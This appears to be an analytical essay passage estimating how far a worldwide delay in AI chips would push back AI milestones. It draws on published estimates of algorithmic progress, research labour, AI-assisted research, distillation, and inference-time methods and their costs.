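The usual starting point is the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic progress in language models was about 3x a year between 2012 and 2023. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text in its training data. They then let each parameter and each piece of text count for more in later years, and fitted the rate of increase to results from published models.

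The fit assumes all labs have equally good algorithms at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower than estimated. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With updated data, the 95% interval for the original estimate runs from 1.5x to 64x.

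In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To measure the effect of compute alone, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, much as Whitfill and colleagues did with Llama 3.1. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data, and estimated that contribution at about 6x a year.

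This estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation sets the value of compute. Llama 2 gives 4x a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. The central estimate rose to 9x when they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

In the same study, leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on the capability scale, and the researchers estimate that they would have gained about 0.3 with training compute held fixed. A year without compute growth would therefore still bring a little over half of the usual progress, which implies that forecast dates would move 5 to 6 months later. The fixed-compute estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the delay could be anywhere from 10 months to 1 month.

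Ho's best guess is now 10x a year, including post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or a reasoning model). His 80% interval runs from 2x to 50x, and he admits that the figure might change from one day to the next. He also finds it helpful to compare OpenAI's GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which requires no complicated statistics. gpt-oss-20b, released five years later, used about as much training compute but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Among OpenAI's models without reasoning, the trend on that test implies that algorithms improve 2x to 5x a year.

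That comparison shows that final training runs of a fixed size can keep producing better models for years. But the research behind those improvements may still have needed new chips, since OpenAI had far more compute for experiments in 2025 than in 2020.

### Why catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly other developers can match existing AI capabilities. Aaron Scher calls this catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

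Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median estimate was a 16x drop a year, and an average that gave more weight to the estimates he trusted was about 60x.

The individual lines range from 2x a year to about 30,000x, and some rest on only two or three models. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the results. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 16x and 44x, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and because reasoning models shift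 some of the compute from training to use. However, the critic's forecast for the following year implied progress of about 13x, and both agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up. Overall, Scher expects 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance and took only 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. A leading lab can't use distillation to go beyond the best existing model, because there is no better model to distill. Followers also benefit from knowing that a result is possible, and sometimes from knowing how the leader got it.

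The table shows how far a one-year freeze would push back the arrival date at each rate of algorithmic progress, if physical compute normally grows 3.6x a year and the freeze doesn't change how fast algorithms improve.

| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Shift from a one-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 6.5 months |
| Benchmark study, 2025 | 6x | 5 months |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10x | 4.5 months |
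| Catch-up, median | 16x | 4 months |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60x | 3 months |

Even the 60x estimate is well below the 168x needed for a pass-through of 0.2, and only the top of Scher's interval exceeds 168x. Also, the catch-up rows suggest how quickly a follower could reach a milestone after someone else had passed it, whereas the forecasts predict when anyone will first reach it.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

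The table assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace while hardware stood still. Nearly all the measurements come from years when compute was growing fast, so they can't confirm this.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the most direct evidence against the idea that algorithmic progress makes up for missing hardware. Hans Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it by less than 10x. The exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Transformers needed about 8x less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy target and 29x less to reach a harder one, so their advantage grew with scale.

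Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated this advantage to the training runs of 2023 and got 352x. A better balance between model size and training data gave another 3.7x, also because training runs had become large. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain of 3,360x, which averages 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023.

If those 88% of doublings appear only as training runs get bigger, most algorithmic progress stops when the runs stop growing. During a one-year freeze, algorithms would then improve by about 1.1x instead of 2.1x. By the spillover formula from the time-horizon model, that freeze would move the arrival date back by about 11.5 months. If algorithms kept improving by 2.1x a year regardless of scale, the delay would be 7.5 months.

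Gundlach and colleagues also show how a measured rate of efficiency growth can hide this problem. They consider a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the model at a time. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs of the same capability, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The 63% growth comes entirely from building larger models, so a hardware freeze would end it.

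Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of effect in 2024 and judged it negligible. They allowed the benefit from larger models and more data to change over time, and the fitted changes were very small. A version that relied on these changes alone predicted results about as well as a model with no algorithmic progress. The MIT experiments isolate the effect better than a fit to historical models can, but they extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also cover innovations only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

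Ho wrote in February 2026 that AI capabilities had risen over the previous year with little growth in training compute. He thinks this is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale. Developers now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and build environments where AI learns to carry out tasks. Ho suspects this work accounts for most of what researchers have been calling algorithmic progress.

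Data may also be the best use for money that a company can't spend on chips. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on it, and hiring experts to write problems doesn't require a new data center. But generating synthetic data and training on practice tasks take compute, and developers may benefit from filtering web text only once. A freeze would probably slow work on data less than it would slow the search for new model designs, though nobody has measured by how much.

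### Researchers in place of chips

A hardware shortage also affects algorithmic research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a released model. Similar estimates exist for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models.

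Because so much compute goes to experiments, a lab could keep its next model on schedule during a one-year hardware freeze. Raising the final training run's share from 10% to 36% would replace the missing 3.6x growth in compute. Experiments would then have 29% less compute than the year before and 80% less than the lab had planned, which would slow discoveries for later models.

How much a hardware delay would hurt depends on whether researchers can substitute for chips. Economists often estimate this from spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of the budget shows roughly how much output rises when the company buys 1% more of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, and they use a figure of about 3x a year for growth in research staff.

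Suppose that labour's share of research is also a third, and that the research workforce keeps growing 3x a year while compute stands still. Research effort then doubles a third as often as before. In a long freeze, algorithmic progress would eventually slow from 3x a year to about 1.4x. By the same spillover formula, a one-year freeze causes a long-run shift of about 10 months, compared with 6.5 months if algorithmic progress doesn't slow.

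In Kwa's simplified model for METR, a company would need a very large increase in research staff to remove the delay by hiring. The model gives labour 12% to 35% of the weight in research. With his middle values and no automation, research labour would have to jump about 470-fold to cancel a one-year freeze. With the values in his ranges that most favour labour and software progress, it would still have to jump about 19-fold. The increases are so large because extra researchers add less and less without extra chips, and because each discovery makes the next one harder.

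AI could supply that labour by taking over some tasks so that people can concentrate on the rest. But a 19-fold increase would require the automated share of research tasks to rise from about 38% to 97%, close to the model's 99% milestone.

Kwa's equation assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other, but there is little direct evidence on this. In a 2025 study, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu compared how labs changed their mix of researchers and compute as relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, so that assessment is partly their own.

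Besides the poor data, another uncertainty is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the final training run. If they do, a freeze may harm research less than it first appears, because the lab could still run about as many experiments as it would with normal hardware growth, when the added compute would go into making each experiment larger. However, researchers would learn nothing about how their ideas work at the next scale up, and the transformer's advantage became clear mainly at larger scales.

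Anson Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needs experiments. A lab could give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### When AI does the research

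The most optimistic scenario for making up for missing hardware is a software-only singularity, in which AI research speeds itself up without new chips. This requires software efficiency to more than double each time cumulative research doubles, and published estimates of the gain per doubling fall both above and below that threshold.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that those estimates are too low because they are based on algorithms improving by only 3x a year. If the true rate is higher, the same research effort has achieved more than estimated, and a software-driven acceleration becomes more likely.

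Ho accepts the correction but thinks it leaves out a more important problem. The models treat gains that may have come from larger training runs as the result of research, so they could overstate what AI researchers would achieve without more compute. Supporters of the acceleration can answer that a large population of expert AI researchers might discover methods that work well at today's scale, or build better training data. Ho can't rule this out, but asks why people haven't already found such methods if they are easy to find. He considers an acceleration less likely than he did before he looked into the question.

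Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is today. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour or compute, a stricter version of the hardware freeze. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their estimate, the acceleration begins once each additional ECI point raises research productivity by 15%.

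To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If the entire 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey came with those 16 points, each point added about 9%, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because the survey probably overstates the gain and faster engineering speeds up only part of research.

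Feedback below the threshold would still partly offset a freeze. If compute and staff both stopped growing, algorithms would improve about 2.5x in the first year and 1.9x in the second, according to a simple version of their equations that assumes no diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time. Without help from AI, the first-year figure would be 2.1x. Fully offsetting the freeze would take 10.8x in each year.

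The threshold depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use 3x a year, which gives a threshold of 15% per point. With Ho's 10x and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would already exceed it. But if Claude only doubles engineers' productivity, each point adds about 4%, which is below both thresholds. The evidence is too weak to show whether AI research is above the threshold.

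The feedback seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models.

Faster progress of this kind may come in spurts, because AI is better at some parts of research than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, the other would still need as much as before. To make up for a missing 3.6x in compute, AI would need to improve a process that accounts for at least 72% of the total.

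Better algorithms can also achieve only so much without chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithmic gains count only up to the level of training compute. Discoveries made during a freeze would then accumulate unused. AI would follow the hardware schedule and reach each milestone a year late, even after the chips arrived.

### Developers with fewer chips

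Some developers already work with much less compute than the leaders, so their progress is a partial test of whether better algorithms can make up for missing hardware. Algorithms are a poor substitute if these developers fall far behind, but better methods may be making up the difference if they stay close.

With compute growing 3.6x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms should trail by almost a year. If algorithms improve 10x a year, it should trail by about eight months. If algorithms improve 3x a year and the developer trails by only four months, it is getting about 4.5 times as much from each operation as the leader.

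The best-known example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months despite using less training compute. Ho thinks this is less surprising if software improves severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. He also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese models have kept up with American ones.

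To the extent that distillation explains DeepSeek's success, that success is weak evidence about the effects of a shortage that affects everyone. A follower saves compute by learning from a model that the leader has already used compute to train. In a worldwide hardware delay, the leader would also be short of chips, so its next model would arrive late. Followers might catch up in the meantime, but they would then have no better model to copy.

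Leading labs may also depend on large earlier models more than their published training figures suggest. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from the larger GPT-4.5. If so, some of the apparent algorithmic progress at the frontier comes from compute that OpenAI had already used to train GPT-4.5. A lab could keep distilling from such a model during a freeze, but it would gain less each time until it could train a larger one.

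Developers with few chips are also an imperfect test of a hardware delay, because their stock may still be growing. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can then run larger experiments each year, so its algorithms could improve at the usual pace even if compute is essential to research. A better test would be a capable developer whose compute stopped growing for a year or more while it had no stronger models to learn from.

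## Whether inference-time methods make up for missing hardware

A lab that can't train a bigger model can still get better results from its existing models by using inference-time methods, such as letting a model reason for longer or make several attempts at a task. If training compute normally grows 3.6x a year, these methods have to make up for a 3.6x shortfall in training compute after a one-year delay and a shortfall of about 13x after a two-year delay.

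On many tasks, inference-time methods can make up for a one-year hardware delay by using roughly four to seven times as much computation per task. But this computation runs on the same delayed chips, and forecasts based on recent trends already assume that AI will use more of it every year.

### How a trained model gives better answers

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. If it writes intermediate steps before answering, it does more computation in total, and each step can build on earlier ones or correct them. Developers train reasoning models to do this well.

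Repeated sampling means attempting the same problem many times. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 51% for 14 attempts and 92% for 50. Something still has to pick out the right answer, which automatic tests can do for computer code but not for a business plan. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model of this process and finds that extra samples are a better use of compute than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

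Search applies the same idea to unfinished solutions. The system tries several next steps, estimates which look promising and devotes more computation to those. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, does this with moves.

Tools and context management can help without extra computation. A model can use a calculator for sums it might get wrong and a web browser to find facts it never learned. Context management controls what the model keeps from earlier in a long task, such as its past reasoning or a summary of it, so it doesn't have to work everything out again.

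### What it costs to replace training

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) expected that for most language tasks, cutting training compute tenfold would require 10 to 100 times as much inference compute to match performance. When solutions are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, a million times more inference compute could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 or more, but they had seen this only in coding problems and formal proofs.

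The amount of training that extra search can replace also depends on how good the system already is. Villalobos and Atkinson tested AlphaZero-style agents on the board game Hex. Weak players needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a 10-fold cut in training compute, while strong players needed about 13 times as much to make up for a 40-fold cut. Close to perfect play, more search could no longer make up for less training.

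In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared individual methods by their "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute a model would have needed to improve its score as much as the method did.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9x on many benchmarks | 10x |
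| A verifier chooses the best of 100 answers | Over 26x on a mathematics benchmark | 200x |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10x on a coding benchmark | About 80x |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | No increase |

Every gain in the table is larger than the 3.6x lost to a one-year delay. But more training improves a model at almost everything, while giving it a calculator only improves its arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Developers have also used these methods for years, so a lab whose chips arrive late can't get the same gains a second time.

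More recent data on reasoning models gives a similar exchange rate. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The best models in one group needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. That is 14.4 times as many tokens, though the article's summary implies about 25 times. The difference in computation may be smaller, because models with less training are usually smaller and use less computation per token. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) uses a less favourable rate, in which matching 100 times more training takes about 1,000 times more inference.

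We can use these rates to calculate how much more inference it would take to make up for a hardware delay. If replacing a factor of 10 in training takes 14.4 times as much inference, replacing a factor of 3.6 takes 14.4^(log₁₀ 3.6), or 4.4 times as much. The table repeats this calculation for the other rates.

| Source of the rate | Inference that replaces 10x of training | Extra inference after a one-year slip | Extra inference after a two-year slip |
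|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 10x | 3.6x | 13x |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | 14.4x | 4.4x | 19x |
| Ord | 32x | 6.8x | 47x |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end | 100x | 13x | 170x |

The two-year figures are less reliable because the trade works only over a limited range. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute do better at any token budget. The trade also works less well on some tasks. He compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which used nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. It generally had the advantage on the harder benchmarks, so inference may be a poor substitute for training on the kind of work AGI forecasts are about.

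A lab could also save training compute by training a larger model on less text, which can give the same quality. Labs now tend to train small models on large amounts of text, because small models take less compute to run. By Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, a lab that had made its models as small as possible could cut training compute by a factor of 3.6 by roughly doubling the compute per token. Making up for a two-year delay this way would use almost all of that saving. It would also increase the compute needed for repeated sampling. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a lab planning to sample many answers should train a small model on even more text, so a lab can't take full advantage of both methods.

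### GPT-5's smaller training run

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best evidence that inference-time methods can make up for a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. This is likely because OpenAI put more effort into post-training, which taught the model to reason.

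Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new reasoning techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of ten. In its example, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with only $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training. A factor of ten is about 22 months of growth at 3.6x a year, which would more than make up for a one-year delay and nearly make up for a two-year one.

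Part of this gain came from better training, but Ord argues that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning. In one of his examples, the new training let a model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

But GPT-5 doesn't show that a lab can keep progressing without new hardware, because the comparison with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Even with that compute, a shortage of time and experimental compute probably kept OpenAI from using the new techniques on a larger model. A hardware freeze would have made that shortage worse.

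The saving will also be hard to repeat. Post-training used to take about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so labs could multiply it many times while adding little to the total. Ord estimates that once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL), the main technique for training models to reason, makes the whole training run take 5.5 times as much compute.

### Two scores for the same model

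A more recent example involves no retraining. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects the model to the games) and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra scored higher with the adapter, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. On the cases it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. It still scored 96.7% with the adapter when the reasoning setting was "none".

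This kind of gain is the most useful during a chip shortage because it saves inference compute. Longer reasoning can also save compute if it avoids wasted moves. With the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7% and reduced the cost from about $38,000 to $26,000.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old context. Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). News reports often compare that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from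 different harnesses. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of a better model with that of better context management.

A result on one benchmark is enough to prove that a large gain without retraining is possible. But the gain can't be converted into an equivalent amount of training compute, because nobody has published a curve of Astra's score against its training compute. The gain may also be much smaller on other tasks. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

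OpenAI designed Astra to use its earlier reasoning, which the Standard harness removes, so some of the 37-point difference probably comes from restoring it. Once a product preserves the reasoning, it can't get the same improvement again. OpenAI would also have added these features without a chip shortage, so they don't offset a delay.

### Inference needs the delayed chips too

When new chips are late, a company has less compute for running models as well as for training them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size grows 3.4x a year. It also estimates that demand for tokens grows very roughly 10x a year, so capacity may be scarce even if the hardware arrives on time.

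If a company's inference capacity normally grows at this rate but stops growing for a year, the company can run only 1/3.4 of the computation it had planned. If it also needs 4.4 to 6.8 times as much computation per task to make up for weaker training, it can complete only 1/15 to 1/23 of the tasks it had planned. Moving chips from training to inference would reduce this shortfall but widen the training gap.

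More efficient software could make up for some of the missing hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6x. Some of the difference may come from software improvements, which would continue during a hardware freeze, but some may come from faster memory on new chips. Leading labs could also buy capacity from others, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

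How much the shortage matters depends on the milestone. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models. If every task took 6.8 times as much computation, those agents would do the work of 5 million to 25 million. That is more than enough to automate research at one company, but far from enough to replace most of the world's office workers.

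Davidson's takeoff model allows labs to replace some training with longer thinking at inference time, and in his central case they would have plenty of compute for it. But this substitution would bring full automation forward by about five years with or without a hardware delay. Compute for inference would also be less plentiful if AGI needed a much smaller training run, as the 2025 update assumes.

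### What the recent trend already includes

The time horizons METR measures have grown quickly since 2024 partly because models reason for longer. A forecast that extends this trend already includes further gains from longer reasoning. Counting those gains again as compensation for late hardware would understate how much the delay pushes back AGI.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), estimates that the number of tokens AI generates per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years, an average of 5.2x a year. If the forecast already relies on that growth continuing, a lab trying to offset a one-year slip has to multiply tokens per task by a further 4.4 to 6.8, for a total increase of 23 to 35 times in one year.

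During a freeze, a lab might not achieve even the usual 5.2x. A model that counts only lost training compute would then understate the delay. Cotra's original forecast is less prone to this problem because it doesn't extend a trend from the reasoning era.

### Ord and Epoch AI on whether the costs last

Even if a lab has enough chips to reach a milestone on time by using more inference, few customers may be able to pay for the result. A lab can spread the one-time cost of training over many users, but it pays for longer reasoning with every use. Ord thinks this cost will grow as AI becomes more capable, while Epoch AI thinks it will fall quickly for any given capability.

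Ord's case starts with two graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL training would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference. OpenAI's later training curve for o3 fits the same pattern. Ord concludes that RL will soon become too expensive to scale much further, which leaves longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into better performance.

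Ord then used a METR chart to estimate what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour at its most efficient task length, but $350 at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. Ord warns that the chart covers few models and that METR may have overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models. If the pattern is real, the first AI to reach a new time horizon may be too expensive to use widely.

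Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5x to 10x a year. It also doubts the RL comparison, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the graphs' compute axes and RL methods have probably improved since.

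Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend it reports might not last. Developers often cut costs through distillation, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find evidence for both sides of the dispute. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen very fast, but much of the progress on benchmarks has come from using more expensive models.

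The two sides mostly describe costs at different times. Ord's costs apply when AI first reaches a new level, and Epoch AI's falling costs apply afterwards. An AGI forecast predicts when AGI will first arrive, so Ord's figures are the better guide to what it would cost to keep the original date. Epoch AI's figures are more useful for estimating how soon others could afford the same capability.

Epoch AI gives the example of a difficult programming job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it. If hardware were delayed by one year, doing the job on the original date would cost about $340,000 at Ord's exchange rate. If costs fall 5x to 10x a year, the cost would return to $50,000 in 10 to 14 months. With a two-year delay, the job would initially cost about $2.3 million, and the cost would take 20 to 29 months to return to $50,000. In Ord's view, each new capability would bring a similar surcharge,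 so wide use would keep lagging behind the first demonstrations.

A freeze would also slow the fall in costs, because some of it comes from better chips. Dividing out Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49x a year for hardware leaves costs falling by 3.4x to 6.7x a year. The surcharge from a one-year slip would then take 12 to 19 months to disappear.

At the growth rates Epoch AI measured, better algorithms would make up for the missing training compute 6.5 months after the original date if hardware is delayed by one year, and 13 months after it if the delay is two years. Paying for extra inference would therefore get the capability about 6 months sooner in the one-year case, at around 7 times the usual cost per task, and about 13 months sooner in the two-year case, at around 47 times the usual cost.

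Most customers would probably wait, but an AI company might use that much computation to speed up its own research. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested in 2023 that companies could use versions of their models that require more computation for this purpose. A company might be able to spare seven times the usual computation for a limited number of important research tasks. At 47 times, it would have to give up many more of the experiments its researchers need to make progress.
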